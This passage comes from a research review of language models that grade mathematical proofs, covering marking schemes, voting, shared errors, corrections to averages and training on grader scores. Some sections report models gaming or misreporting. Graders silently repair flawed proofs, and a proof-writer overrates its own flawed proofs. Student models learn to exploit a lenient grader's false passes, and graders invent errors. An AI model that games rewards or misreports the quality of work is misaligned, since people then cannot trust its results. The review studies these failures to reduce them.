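Ma and colleagues also varied the instructions for using the marking scheme. The flexible version let the grader credit equivalent steps in a different method, while the strict version required it to follow the scheme exactly and penalise any deviation.

| Grader | Average error, flexible | Average error, strict | Average score compared with experts', flexible | Average score compared with experts', strict |
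|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | +0.63 | +0.32 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | +0.76 | +0.40 |

The flexible instructions worked better for o3, the strongest of the three models, and the strict ones worked better for the other two. The researchers suggest that a strong model can recognise when an unfamiliar step serves the same purpose as one in the marking scheme, while a weaker model gives too many points unless the rules are strict.

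The strict instructions lowered all three graders' scores by about the same amount, 0.3 to 0.4 points. They could have helped two graders simply because those two were too generous, and hurt the third because it wasn't. They also made all three graders worse at ranking the proofs of a given problem, so the weaker graders probably weren't judging the mathematics any better. If so, a developer should choose between the two versions by checking whether the grader is too generous, whatever its general ability.

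### Where the best grader still went wrong

The final grader, ProofGrader, is o3 given a reference solution, a marking scheme and flexible instructions. It grades each proof five times and takes the median score. Its average error was 0.93 points, and 78% of its scores were within one point of the experts'. It scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low.

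To find out why, the researchers read 50 of the proofs that ProofGrader had misjudged badly. It gave undeserved points to some proofs whose sections and lemmas matched the marking scheme but whose central claim was false. It also tended to treat a false claim as a true one that merely lacked a proof. One solver's whole argument relied on an expression never being negative. The expression can be negative, so the argument failed, but the proof still got partial credit. Other proofs earned points for an elaborate method that the solver had never shown to apply.

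Several of the harsh scores went to proofs that started badly and recovered. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with wrong equations, started again and reached a valid proof. Human graders marked the final argument, while ProofGrader also deducted points for the abandoned one. ProofGrader also sometimes penalised a single mistake twice, by withholding the points for each step the mistake affected and then deducting more for a major error. In a geometry proof, one mislabelled point led it to treat all later statements about angles as unproved.

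### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

A grader with small errors should be good at picking the best of several attempts. To test this, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. A grader then chose one proof per problem. These are the experts' average scores for the chosen proofs:

| How the proof was chosen | Average score (of 7) |
|---|---|
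| Yes/no grader | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Best proof according to the experts | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the yes/no grader and always picking the best proof. A yes/no grader is at a disadvantage here even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose 15 of the proofs are worth 0 points and one is worth 5. A perfect yes/no grader rejects all 16 because none is fully correct, so the pick is random and earns about 0.3 points on average. A grader that scores each proof can pick the one worth 5.

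ProofGrader also did better than comparing proofs in pairs. For 16 proofs, it needs 80 gradings, which is fewer than the 120 comparisons needed to compare every pair but more than the 15 in a knockout tournament. An average of 4.14 doesn't show how many of the chosen proofs were complete, which matters most to someone who needs a correct proof.

### Matching a proof to a similar reference

A marking scheme based on one solution can undervalue progress by another method. Experts who reviewed early versions of Gemini's schemes noticed this in an olympiad problem that asked solvers to prove a bound. Gemini's scheme gave partial credit for completing steps of the official solution, whereas the competition's own scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the solver had proved, by any method.

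*RefGrader* tackles this by collecting many reference solutions to each problem, in this case from an online forum for competition mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro then works through five steps, each in a separate call. Take the earlier problem of proving that the first n odd numbers add up to n²:

1. The model sorts the reference solutions into groups by similarity. The inductions would form one group, however their authors worded them, and the telescoping and reversal proofs would form two more.
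2. It finds the group most similar to the candidate proof. A proof that writes the sum backwards would go with the reversal proofs.
3. It breaks down the matching reference into its main ideas and the smaller steps that each idea requires.
4. It writes a marking scheme by dividing 7 points among the main ideas. For the reversal proof, it might give 3 points for pairing the two sums, 2 for showing that each column adds up to 2n, and 2 for drawing the conclusion.
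5. It looks for errors in the candidate, both directly and by checking whether any step contradicts the reference, and then applies the marking scheme.

The faulty induction from earlier would be matched to the valid inductions because it closely resembles them. This match helps expose the error, since the reference has 2k + 1 where the candidate has 2k − 1. Only matching and grading must be repeated for each new candidate, so a developer can do the other three steps once per problem and reuse the results.

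The researchers tested the method on the MathArena solutions and on Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to 90 problems from IMO shortlists, from which each year's olympiad problems come. One variant gave more points for ideas that are harder to think of. Another gave points for milestones, which are intermediate results that count however the solver proves them.

| Method | Average error, MathArena | Average error, IMO shortlists |
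|---|---|---|
| Single step, blind | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Similar reference, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| All five steps | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| All five steps, more points for harder ideas | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| All five steps, points for milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

As on ProofBench, the marking scheme accounted for most of the improvement. Repeating the single-step grading and averaging the scores brought no consistent gain, so extra computation alone can't explain the improvement. Adding steps doesn't help by itself either. When Ma and colleagues had o3 list a proof's errors in one call and score the proof in a second, its average grading error rose from 0.96 to 1.07.

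The experiment doesn't show how much it helps to match a proof with a similar reference, because no version of the grading method used a randomly chosen reference. It also can't show how well the method grades a proof whose approach none of the references use. Such a proof would still go to the nearest group, and the grader would score it by a scheme written for a different argument. The milestone variant should work best for these proofs, since some intermediate results appear in several approaches.

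### Accurate averages, wrong verdicts

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) reports a much more impressive figure for a similar grader, ProofAutoGrader. The paper's benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, is separate from ProofBench and has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. ProofAutoGrader is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem, and it gives each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. The researchers used it to score 840 proofs by 14 models, then compared each model's average score with its average from human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

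These correlations are between averages, so they can be high even if many individual scores are wrong. In this invented example, three solvers each write four proofs:

| Solver | Experts' scores | Grader's scores | Average from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 0, 7, 6 | 0, 7, 6, 7 | 5.0 |
| B | 0, 7, 0, 1 | 7, 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |

The grader gets all 12 scores wrong, yet the correlation between the averages is exactly 1. Scoring everything too high by the same amount wouldn't lower the correlation either.

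Real errors don't cancel this neatly, but the correlation can still be high. Suppose each proof either passes or fails, and a grader gives the wrong verdict on a random tenth of them. With 30 problems and 14 models as different in ability as these were on the basic set, the correlation would typically be about 0.96, even though about 42 of the 420 verdicts would be wrong. With a fifth of the verdicts wrong, it would be about 0.89. The correlation also depends on how much the models differ. It was 0.87 when ProofAutoGrader scored 170 of Google's internal systems on the advanced problems.

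Luong and colleagues built a second test, for grading single proofs, from 1,000 solutions with human scores. A grader had to sort each solution into one of four categories, from correct to incorrect. The best model, o3, chose the right one 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The graders in this test had no reference solutions or guidelines, so 54% isn't ProofAutoGrader's accuracy. The gap between 0.96 and 54% comes partly from that difference and partly from averaging.

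ProofAutoGrader made serious mistakes on individual proofs, sometimes by being too lenient and sometimes by being too harsh. One solver knew that A ≥ B and A ≥ C, and concluded that B ≥ C. That doesn't follow (A could be 10, B 1 and C 5), but the grader missed the error. Another solver found a new method that the guidelines didn't cover. One lemma left out a necessary condition that was easy to add, so a human expert gave the solution 6 points, but ProofAutoGrader marked all of it as wrong.

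The instructions may have contributed to that second mistake. They generally allow partial credit only for progress that the guidelines mention, which makes grading more uniform but puts unexpected methods at a disadvantage. But they also tell the grader not to deduct points for abandoned attempts, a rule that might have prevented some of ProofGrader's harsh scores. The researchers recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human graders whenever the score of an individual proof matters.

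### When a marking scheme misleads

Marking schemes don't help every grader. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on their 48 olympiad solutions, most of which contained planted errors. They measured agreement by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a four-point disagreement 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two human experts reached 0.76. No model exceeded 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, or 0.53 without them.

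On average, the extra information helped a little, but the average hides large differences. These are some of the graders' average errors in points:

| Grader | Blind | With reference and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.15 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.06 | 1.62 |
| GPT-5 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.88 | 2.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.70 | 2.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.44 | 3.07 |

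In the most extreme case, Kimi-K2.5 graded a worthless solution to a problem about sharing out a circle of cupcakes. It gave the solution an average of 0.69 points over 16 blind gradings, and 7 points all 16 times when it had the reference solution and marking scheme. When grading blind, it wrote that the solution misunderstood the basic construction and that a later argument was broken. With the reference and scheme, it called the same construction viable and the same argument rigorous. The researchers picked this case because the gap was so large. Over all 48 solutions, the extra information raised Kimi-K2.5's average error by only 0.35 points.

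Their explanation is that a marking scheme changes the task. A blind grader has to judge the proof as a whole, so a fatal error in the first step affects everything that follows. A scheme breaks the proof into separate items, such as "defines a graph" or "applies Hall's theorem", which is a standard result about matching people with things they want. The flawed solution applied Hall's theorem to the wrong graph. A grader that checks each item separately can award the points for the theorem without considering that the graph is wrong.

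Larger models can have this problem too, although Ospanov and colleagues say they don't. In one of their own cases, Gemini 3 Pro noticed the faulty definition in a solution to the cupcake problem and withheld the points for it, but gave full credit for the steps that depended on the definition. Its scores for the solution averaged 5.25, while the experts' averaged 0.

Whether a marking scheme helps probably depends at least as much on the type of proof as on the size of the model. A failed proof on ProofBench often lacks steps that the scheme requires, so the scheme lowers its score. A solution with a planted error still has most of the expected steps, so the scheme can raise its score. Giving Qwen3.5-27B the reference solution and scheme raised its weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.80 on ProofBench, but lowered it from 0.45 to 0.29 on the solutions with planted errors. The two tests may have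 used different model settings, but a model that is too small to use a marking scheme shouldn't have improved so much on ProofBench.

### Arguing for every possible grade

To counter this kind of mistake, Ospanov and colleagues make the grader consider every score before choosing one. Their method, MABGrader, treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between trying each machine and returning to the best one so far. Each of the eight possible scores corresponds to one machine.

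The model first writes the best argument it can for each score from 0 to 7. In a separate call, it then rates how fair one of these arguments is, from 1 to 5, and the program converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1. After every argument has one rating, the program chooses which to rate next by calculating

priority = average rating + 0.25 × √(2 ln t / N),

where t is the number of the current round and N is how often the model has already rated that argument. Suppose that in round 16 the argument for a score of 6 has an average of 0.75 after four ratings, and the argument for 0 has 0.50 after one. Their priorities are 0.75 + 0.29 = 1.04 and 0.50 + 0.59 = 1.09, so the argument for 0 gets the next rating. A score with few ratings thus gets another chance, while one that keeps doing badly soon stops using up computation. There are 16 ratings in all, and if two scores tie at the end,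 the lower one wins.

In the cupcake case, the argument for a score of 0 was that Hall's theorem proves nothing when applied to the wrong graph. The argument for a 6 depended on assuming that the solver had silently corrected the definition, which the text didn't support. MABGrader gave a 0, as the experts had.

The table compares it with taking a majority vote over 16 gradings with ProofGrader's prompt:

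| Model | Weighted kappa, majority vote | Weighted kappa, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The paper's reported improvement of 26.4% is the average of four relative gains that range from zero to 39%. The method mainly helped graders that had been too generous. Gemini 3 Pro's scores went from 1.3 points too high to 0.3 too high, while Qwen3.5-27B's went from 1.9 too high to 1.0 too low. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already too strict, did not improve in kappa. The method lowers scores partly because it chooses the lower score in a tie. In one case, the arguments for 5 and 7 both got full marks for fairness, and only the tie rule produced the experts' score of 5.

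The bandit formula matters less than the arguments. When Qwen3.5-27B rated each of the eight arguments five times, its weighted kappa was 0.56, compared with 0.57 for the bandit method. The bandit method does need fewer ratings, 16 instead of 40. The researchers chose the factor 0.25 by testing several values on the same 48 solutions, so the results may be slightly too optimistic. The method can't be used for blind grading because it relies on a reference and a marking scheme.

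### Having a scheme and choosing one

In the university-level study by Gonzalez and colleagues, switching between two marking schemes barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts. This is consistent with the large effects above, because that study compared two similar schemes, whereas most of the experiments above compare having a scheme with not having one. Replacing the scheme also mattered less than removing it on ProofBench, where a new scheme lowered o3's accuracy by about 0.2 points and having no scheme or reference lowered it by 0.7.

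The mix of proofs probably matters too. Marking schemes help most with partial credit, because they show how far an unfinished proof has got. The experts passed about two thirds of the university-level proofs, so there was less partial credit to get wrong than on ProofBench, where even the best solver scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. A stronger grader may also need less help, since it can solve more of the problems itself. No experiment has yet tested a strong grader on the university proofs without the marking scheme. Such a test would show how much of the difference comes from the proofs and how much from the grader.

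## Repeating, varying and correcting a grader's verdicts

A developer without access to a better grader can still ask the same one more than once, as ProofGrader does when it takes the median of five gradings. Suppose each verdict on a proof is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of three verdicts is then right with probability

3p² − 2p³,

which covers the cases where all three are right and those where exactly two are. The calculation for five verdicts works the same way, with more cases.

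| One verdict right | Majority of three right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |

Voting makes the grader's usual verdict more likely, so it helps on proofs that the grader usually judges correctly and hurts on the rest. An average accuracy of 80% doesn't show which proofs are in which group. One grader might have an 80% chance of being right on every proof, and three votes would raise its accuracy to about 90%. Another might always be right on 80% of the proofs and always wrong on the other 20%, and more votes would not change its accuracy.

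Liu (2026) shows in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that asking a grader twice about each answer in a sample with known verdicts can often tell these cases apart. A majority vote of three is sure to be more accurate than a single verdict if exactly one of the two verdicts is right more than twice as often as both are wrong. For the first grader, the shares are 32% and 4%, so voting will help. For the second, they are 0% and 20%, so the condition isn't met. In Liu's experiments on two language tasks, one model was less accurate than another with a single call but more accurate after voting.

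Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had models check whether research reports and records of coding agents' work met certain criteria. Each of six models voted up to nine times on each criterion, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. On the coding records, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine. On the fifth of the criteria that it usually got wrong, its share of correct verdicts fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven.

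More votes make a verdict more stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases.

### Shared blind spots

A panel of different models should help more than one model asked repeatedly, provided the models make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far this holds for graders that choose the better of two answers. They recorded each grader's errors and calculated the average correlation between pairs of graders, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. A panel of n graders then carries as much evidence as

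n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

independent ones. Their main panel consisted of five small open models, each with two different prompts. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten graders were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent graders, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly more often than one of them alone. Adding weaker models that make different errors doesn't always help. A panel of six frontier and five open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time because the weaker models also made more errors.

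Peng and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% of their errors on the research reports. But each model was wrong on less than a tenth of the criteria, so few of their errors would coincide by chance. If that 16% is the share of two models' combined errors that both made, unrelated errors would have given only about 4%.

The same problem affects models that answer questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

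### Small models grading blind

Naik and colleagues examined how much better prompts can improve a small model's blind grading of proofs. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on three sets of olympiad proofs with human marks. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap in self-consistency was wider, and the smaller models were up to 25% less likely to give the same verdict three times.

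Nearly all of the accuracy gap between the small and frontier models came from false passes. The small models' false-pass rate was on average 13.3 points higher, while false-fail rates differed by an average of only 1.1 points. A stricter prompt that demanded step-by-step checking nearly eliminated false passes for most models, but it made them reject so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

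When the researchers read the false passes, they found two common failures. In one, the grader repeats the flawed step and approves it. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, accepted an invalid way of combining inequalities without examining it further. In the other, the grader repairs the proof without mentioning it. The same model made up the missing argument for a proof that left out part of its case analysis, then passed the proof. In the faulty induction from earlier, a grader making the first mistake would repeat that k² + 2k − 1 equals (k + 1)², and one making the second would read 2k − 1 as 2k + 1.

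One of their prompts addresses the second failure by asking the grader to work out what would have to change for each step to be correct, and to fail the proof if it needs any concrete repair. A grader inclined to fix the induction would then have to report the fix as a reason to fail the proof.

That prompt was one of 12 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developed by trial and error on 200 proofs, 140 of them flawed. GPT-5 Mini had already used reference solutions to describe the flaws, which made it possible to check whether the grader had found the real error. For 137 of the 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the 12 prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to the real error. The strictest prompt alone did so for 108. The small model could therefore recognise most of the errors, but no single prompt led it to all of them.

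Requiring a proof to pass every one of these prompts would reject too many correct proofs, since some of the prompts, used alone, failed up to 37% of them. A second search therefore looked for prompts that work well together. Of the 12 calls in the resulting grader, five repeat a general grading prompt and seven each use a different prompt, such as one that checks whether every theorem's conditions hold or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked. The repair prompt isn't among them. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls pass it.

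Requiring 8 passes out of 12, instead of a bare majority of 7, helps when the grader is too lenient. Suppose each call independently passes 90% of correct proofs and 50% of flawed ones. A threshold of 7 would pass 39% of the flawed proofs. A threshold of 8 would pass 19% of them and still accept more than 99% of the correct ones. Real calls share errors, so the actual benefit is smaller.

Naik and colleagues report gains of up to 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 points in self-consistency. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B's self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%, and its balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, a gain of 9.7 points that slightly exceeds the reported maximum. The prompts also helped the other open models, which is good evidence for them because the search had used only GPT-OSS-120B as the grader.

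Using 12 different prompts worked better on both measures than repeating the best single prompt 12 times, even when the threshold for the repeated prompt was chosen afterwards to suit it. If a model passes a doubtful proof two times in three, 12 identical calls will produce 8 passes on average, which is right at the threshold, so the panel's verdict can easily change from one run to the next. Combining all the instructions in one long prompt worked about as well as an ordinary prompt.

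A small model with the panel still falls short of the best frontier model in some respects. On the largest of the three datasets, GPT-OSS-120B with the panel passed 14% of the flawed proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Some of those proofs were also used to develop the prompts.

### Proposing errors, then checking them

Extra calls can also do different jobs. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) have one model repeatedly split the proof into smaller parts and list possible errors in the whole and in each part. Another model then classifies each suspected error several times as imaginary, minor or serious. The proof fails if any one error gets enough votes for "serious".

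They compared this method with voting on whole proofs, where more votes, up to 64, eventually stopped helping. To make the comparison fair, they set each method's threshold so that it failed at most 5% of correct proofs. These are the shares of wrong proofs that GPT-OSS-120B then rejected, grading without reference solutions:

| Method | Putnam competition problems | Research-level problems |
|---|---|---|
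| Voting on whole proofs | 38% | 36% |
| Proposing and checking errors | 70% | 58% |
| The same, after training the checker | 90% | 62% |

The difference matters most when correct proofs are rare and an expert has to read everything that passes. If 5% of the proofs are correct, the first two Putnam rows imply that the expert would read about 13 proofs for every correct one after voting, and about 7 after the new method. The researchers set these thresholds knowing which proofs were correct. For practical use, they suggest estimating the threshold from a small sample or taking it from similar problems, so a developer may get somewhat worse results.

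### Cheap graders with a reference solution

Small models need less help when they can see a correct proof. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used the 1,000 olympiad solutions that Luong and colleagues had collected with human scores. Each grader received a reference solution and general instructions, but no marking scheme for the problem, and gave 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. A score of 6 or more counted as a pass. These are the results on a sample of 200:

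| Grader | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Majority of these three | 85.5% | 0.67 | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |

GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the majority vote were statistically no worse than the frontier models, within a margin of five points, and cost 4 to 100 times less. Gemma-4-31B was clearly worse. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% came from the best of its four runs, but their average of 85.1% was also no worse by the same standard.

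Grayzel suggests that with a reference solution, a grader can skip work it would have to do when grading blind, which would explain why small models trailed by about 10 points in the blind test but not here. The two studies also used different frontier models and pass marks, so the reference solution may not account for the whole change.

The three open models then graded all 1,000 solutions, 341 of which people had passed. Precision is the share of the proofs passed by the grader that are correct, and recall is the share of correct proofs that the grader passes.

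| Rule | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 0.815 | 0.812 | 87.3% |
| At least two of three pass | 0.744 | 0.912 | 86.3% |
| All three pass | 0.855 | 0.777 | 87.9% |

The differences in agreement between these rules are too small to matter. Requiring all three to pass is better when passing a wrong proof is worse than rejecting a correct one, and otherwise a majority vote is better. Grayzel had predicted that the unanimous rule would also have the highest agreement on 600 solutions held back from the earlier analysis. It tied with the majority vote, but its precision was higher, as it was on ProofBench.

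About one in seven unanimous passes was still wrong. The three graders all passed 45 of the 659 solutions that people had failed. If their errors were unrelated, their individual error rates would predict only about three such cases, so these graders too miss the same kinds of error, or at least have trouble with the same proofs. The scoring scale is part of the cause. People had given 32 of the 45 solutions 4 or 5 points, and a grader that can't give those scores has to choose between 1, a fail, and 6, a pass. Some of the human marks may also be debatable. When GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of the 45 without seeing any earlier scores, it agreed with the people on 15 and with the graders on 10.

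A developer can make a grader stricter by running one model several times instead of using three different models. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with people rose from an average of 85.1% to 88.8% when a proof had to pass in three separate runs. This rule rejects proofs that a lenient grader passes only occasionally, but not those it passes every time.

### Correcting an average

If the aim is to measure a model, and not to judge a particular proof, a developer can leave the grader's mistakes in place and correct the average. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* describes the standard method. Experts mark a small random sample that the grader also marks, and the estimate is

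corrected score = grader's average on the other proofs + average of (expert's verdict − grader's verdict) on the sample,

where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

Suppose a grader passes 57% of 5,000 proofs by one model. On another 100 proofs, it passes 55 and experts pass 45, because it made 12 false passes and 2 false fails. The experts' pass rate is 10 points lower than the grader's, so the corrected score is 57% − 10% = 47%. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, compared with 10 points for the experts' 100 verdicts alone. Matching that precision without the grader would take about 180 expert verdicts. If the grader's verdicts were weighted optimally, it would take about 210.

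The correction applies only to the model whose proofs the experts marked. A grader may be lenient towards one model and strict towards another, so each model needs its own sample.

A different correction works from the grader's two error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. It overrates models that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates better ones. The corrected score is

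(reported score − share of wrong answers passed) / (share of correct answers passed − share of wrong answers passed).

If this grader marks 60% of answers as correct, the true score is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. Here the expert-marked sample can have a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test, as long as the grader's error rates are the same on both. So experts can mark more of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty most.

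### How much expert work a grader can save

The saving depends on the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that, however many verdicts the grader gives, it can multiply the value of a random expert-marked sample by at most

1 / (1 − correlation²).

The argument covers every correction method that is right on average and treats the graded proofs as black boxes. It also shows that if the grader agrees with the experts no more often than the tested model is right, the squared correlation is at most one half. The factor is then at most 2, so the grader can replace no more than half of the expert verdicts.

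The rate at which a grader agrees with experts doesn't determine how many expert verdicts it saves. When the model being graded is strong, a grader can agree with experts often and still save little, because there are few mistakes to find. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 proofs right and the grader agrees with the experts on 90. If the grader passes 5 wrong proofs and fails 5 correct ones, only half of the 10 proofs it fails are wrong. The correlation between its verdicts and the experts' is 0.44, and using the grader makes 100 expert verdicts worth only about 125. If the grader instead fails all 10 wrong proofs along with 10 correct ones, it still agrees with the experts on 90, but their 100 verdicts become worth about 180.

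The researchers often measured savings well below the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed under 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but the limit applies equally to newer models because it depends on how the grader compares with the model it grades.

The limit of 2 doesn't apply if grading is much easier than solving, and a reference solution can help make it easier. Even then, the saving may be modest. In Grayzel's study, the unanimous rule agreed with people on 87.9% of solutions, while only 34% of the solutions were correct, so the grader was far more accurate than the solvers. Its verdicts correlated with the human ones at about 0.73, which gives a saving of a factor of 2.1.

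## Training proof-writing models on a grader's scores

Expert marks on a small sample can correct a grader's average, but they can't undo what a student model has already learned from wrong scores. The usual training loop has four steps:

1. The student writes several proofs of the same theorem.
2. The grader scores each proof.
3. A program subtracts the group's average from each score.
4. The program adjusts the student so that proofs above the average become more likely and proofs below it less likely.

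If four proofs score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting it from each score gives the first proof +0.75 and the others −0.25 each. A grader that overrates every proof by the same amount does no harm, because the subtraction removes the excess. If all four proofs get the same score, the student learns nothing from them.

Developers could reward correct final answers instead, but a model that finds answers may still write poor proofs. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) started with an open model that answered 69% of a set of olympiad-style problems correctly but earned only 6% of the points on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench.

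### Why false passes cost more in training

Suppose 2 of every 100 proofs a model writes are correct, and the grader passes 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. The measured pass rate is then 6.7%, less than five percentage points above the true rate of 2%. But if the model is trained on these grades, almost three quarters of the proofs it is rewarded for are wrong (4.9 of every 6.7).

As with other students, random grading errors mostly average out, but errors that follow a pattern don't. If the grader always passes one kind of flawed proof, the student writes more of them, and the false-pass rate rises even though the grader hasn't changed. If the grader always fails a valid kind of argument, the student learns to avoid it, which is also harmful but doesn't reward invalid arguments.

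The 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* fit this pattern. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while false passes that the student could learn to produce sometimes stopped progress or ruined the model, even if they were rare at first. With random errors, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate,

which is also the factor by which a grader shrinks the measured gap between two models. False passes can be worse even when this factor is the same. In one programming experiment with a factor of 0.3, the student scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

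*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also used programming tasks, where tests give a reliable verdict for comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and reversed every test result in a random share of the groups of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the trained model's average score stayed within 1 point of the 89% it reached without errors. With 30% reversed, the score fell by about 2 points, and with 40% it fell substantially. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, so with 30% reversed, 70% − 30% = 40% of the signal remains.

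The researchers then replaced the tests with a language model that predicted their results. The student's best score was 87% with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 70% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90% with the real tests. Each grader had only one training run. The smaller one may have done worse because it made more errors, because its errors followed a pattern, or both.

A grader can also become less accurate as the model it grades improves. *Checking the Checkers* cites a result in which a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

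### Training the grader as well as the writer

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader and a proof writer in turn so that the grader would not fall behind the writer. The grader is given general instructions but no reference solution.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems from an online forum and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader learned to write an analysis and a score for each proof, with

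reward = 1 − |grader's score − experts' score|.

This formula ignores the analysis. For the faulty induction from earlier, a grader could correctly give 0 but report an error in the case n = 1, which is fine, and still earn the full reward. So experts also scored the quality of the grader's analyses, and the researchers trained a second grader to predict those scores by checking whether the reported errors are real and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the first grader's reward by this quality score reduced the reward for inventing errors. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's scores remained as accurate as before. But the second grader's quality scores were used both to train the first grader and to measure its improvement, so the rise may partly reflect the second grader's mistakes.

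The writer started as a copy of the trained grader. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader easily found flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment too:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − grader's score|) × quality of the self-analysis.

With a self-analysis of perfect quality, the rewards would be:

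| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The writer earns the most reward by finding and fixing its errors before it answers, and the next most by reporting them. However, the formula compares the writer's score for its own proof with the grader's score, not with whether the proof is correct. If the grader passes a fatally flawed proof, a writer that scores the proof 0 earns at most 0.76, while one that scores it 1 can earn the full reward.

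As the writer improved, a single reading was less likely to reveal its mistakes. The researchers used more grading effort to label its new proofs, which then served to train the next version of the grader:

1. The grader analyses each proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports an error, the second grader judges several times whether the error is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported error holds up, it gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

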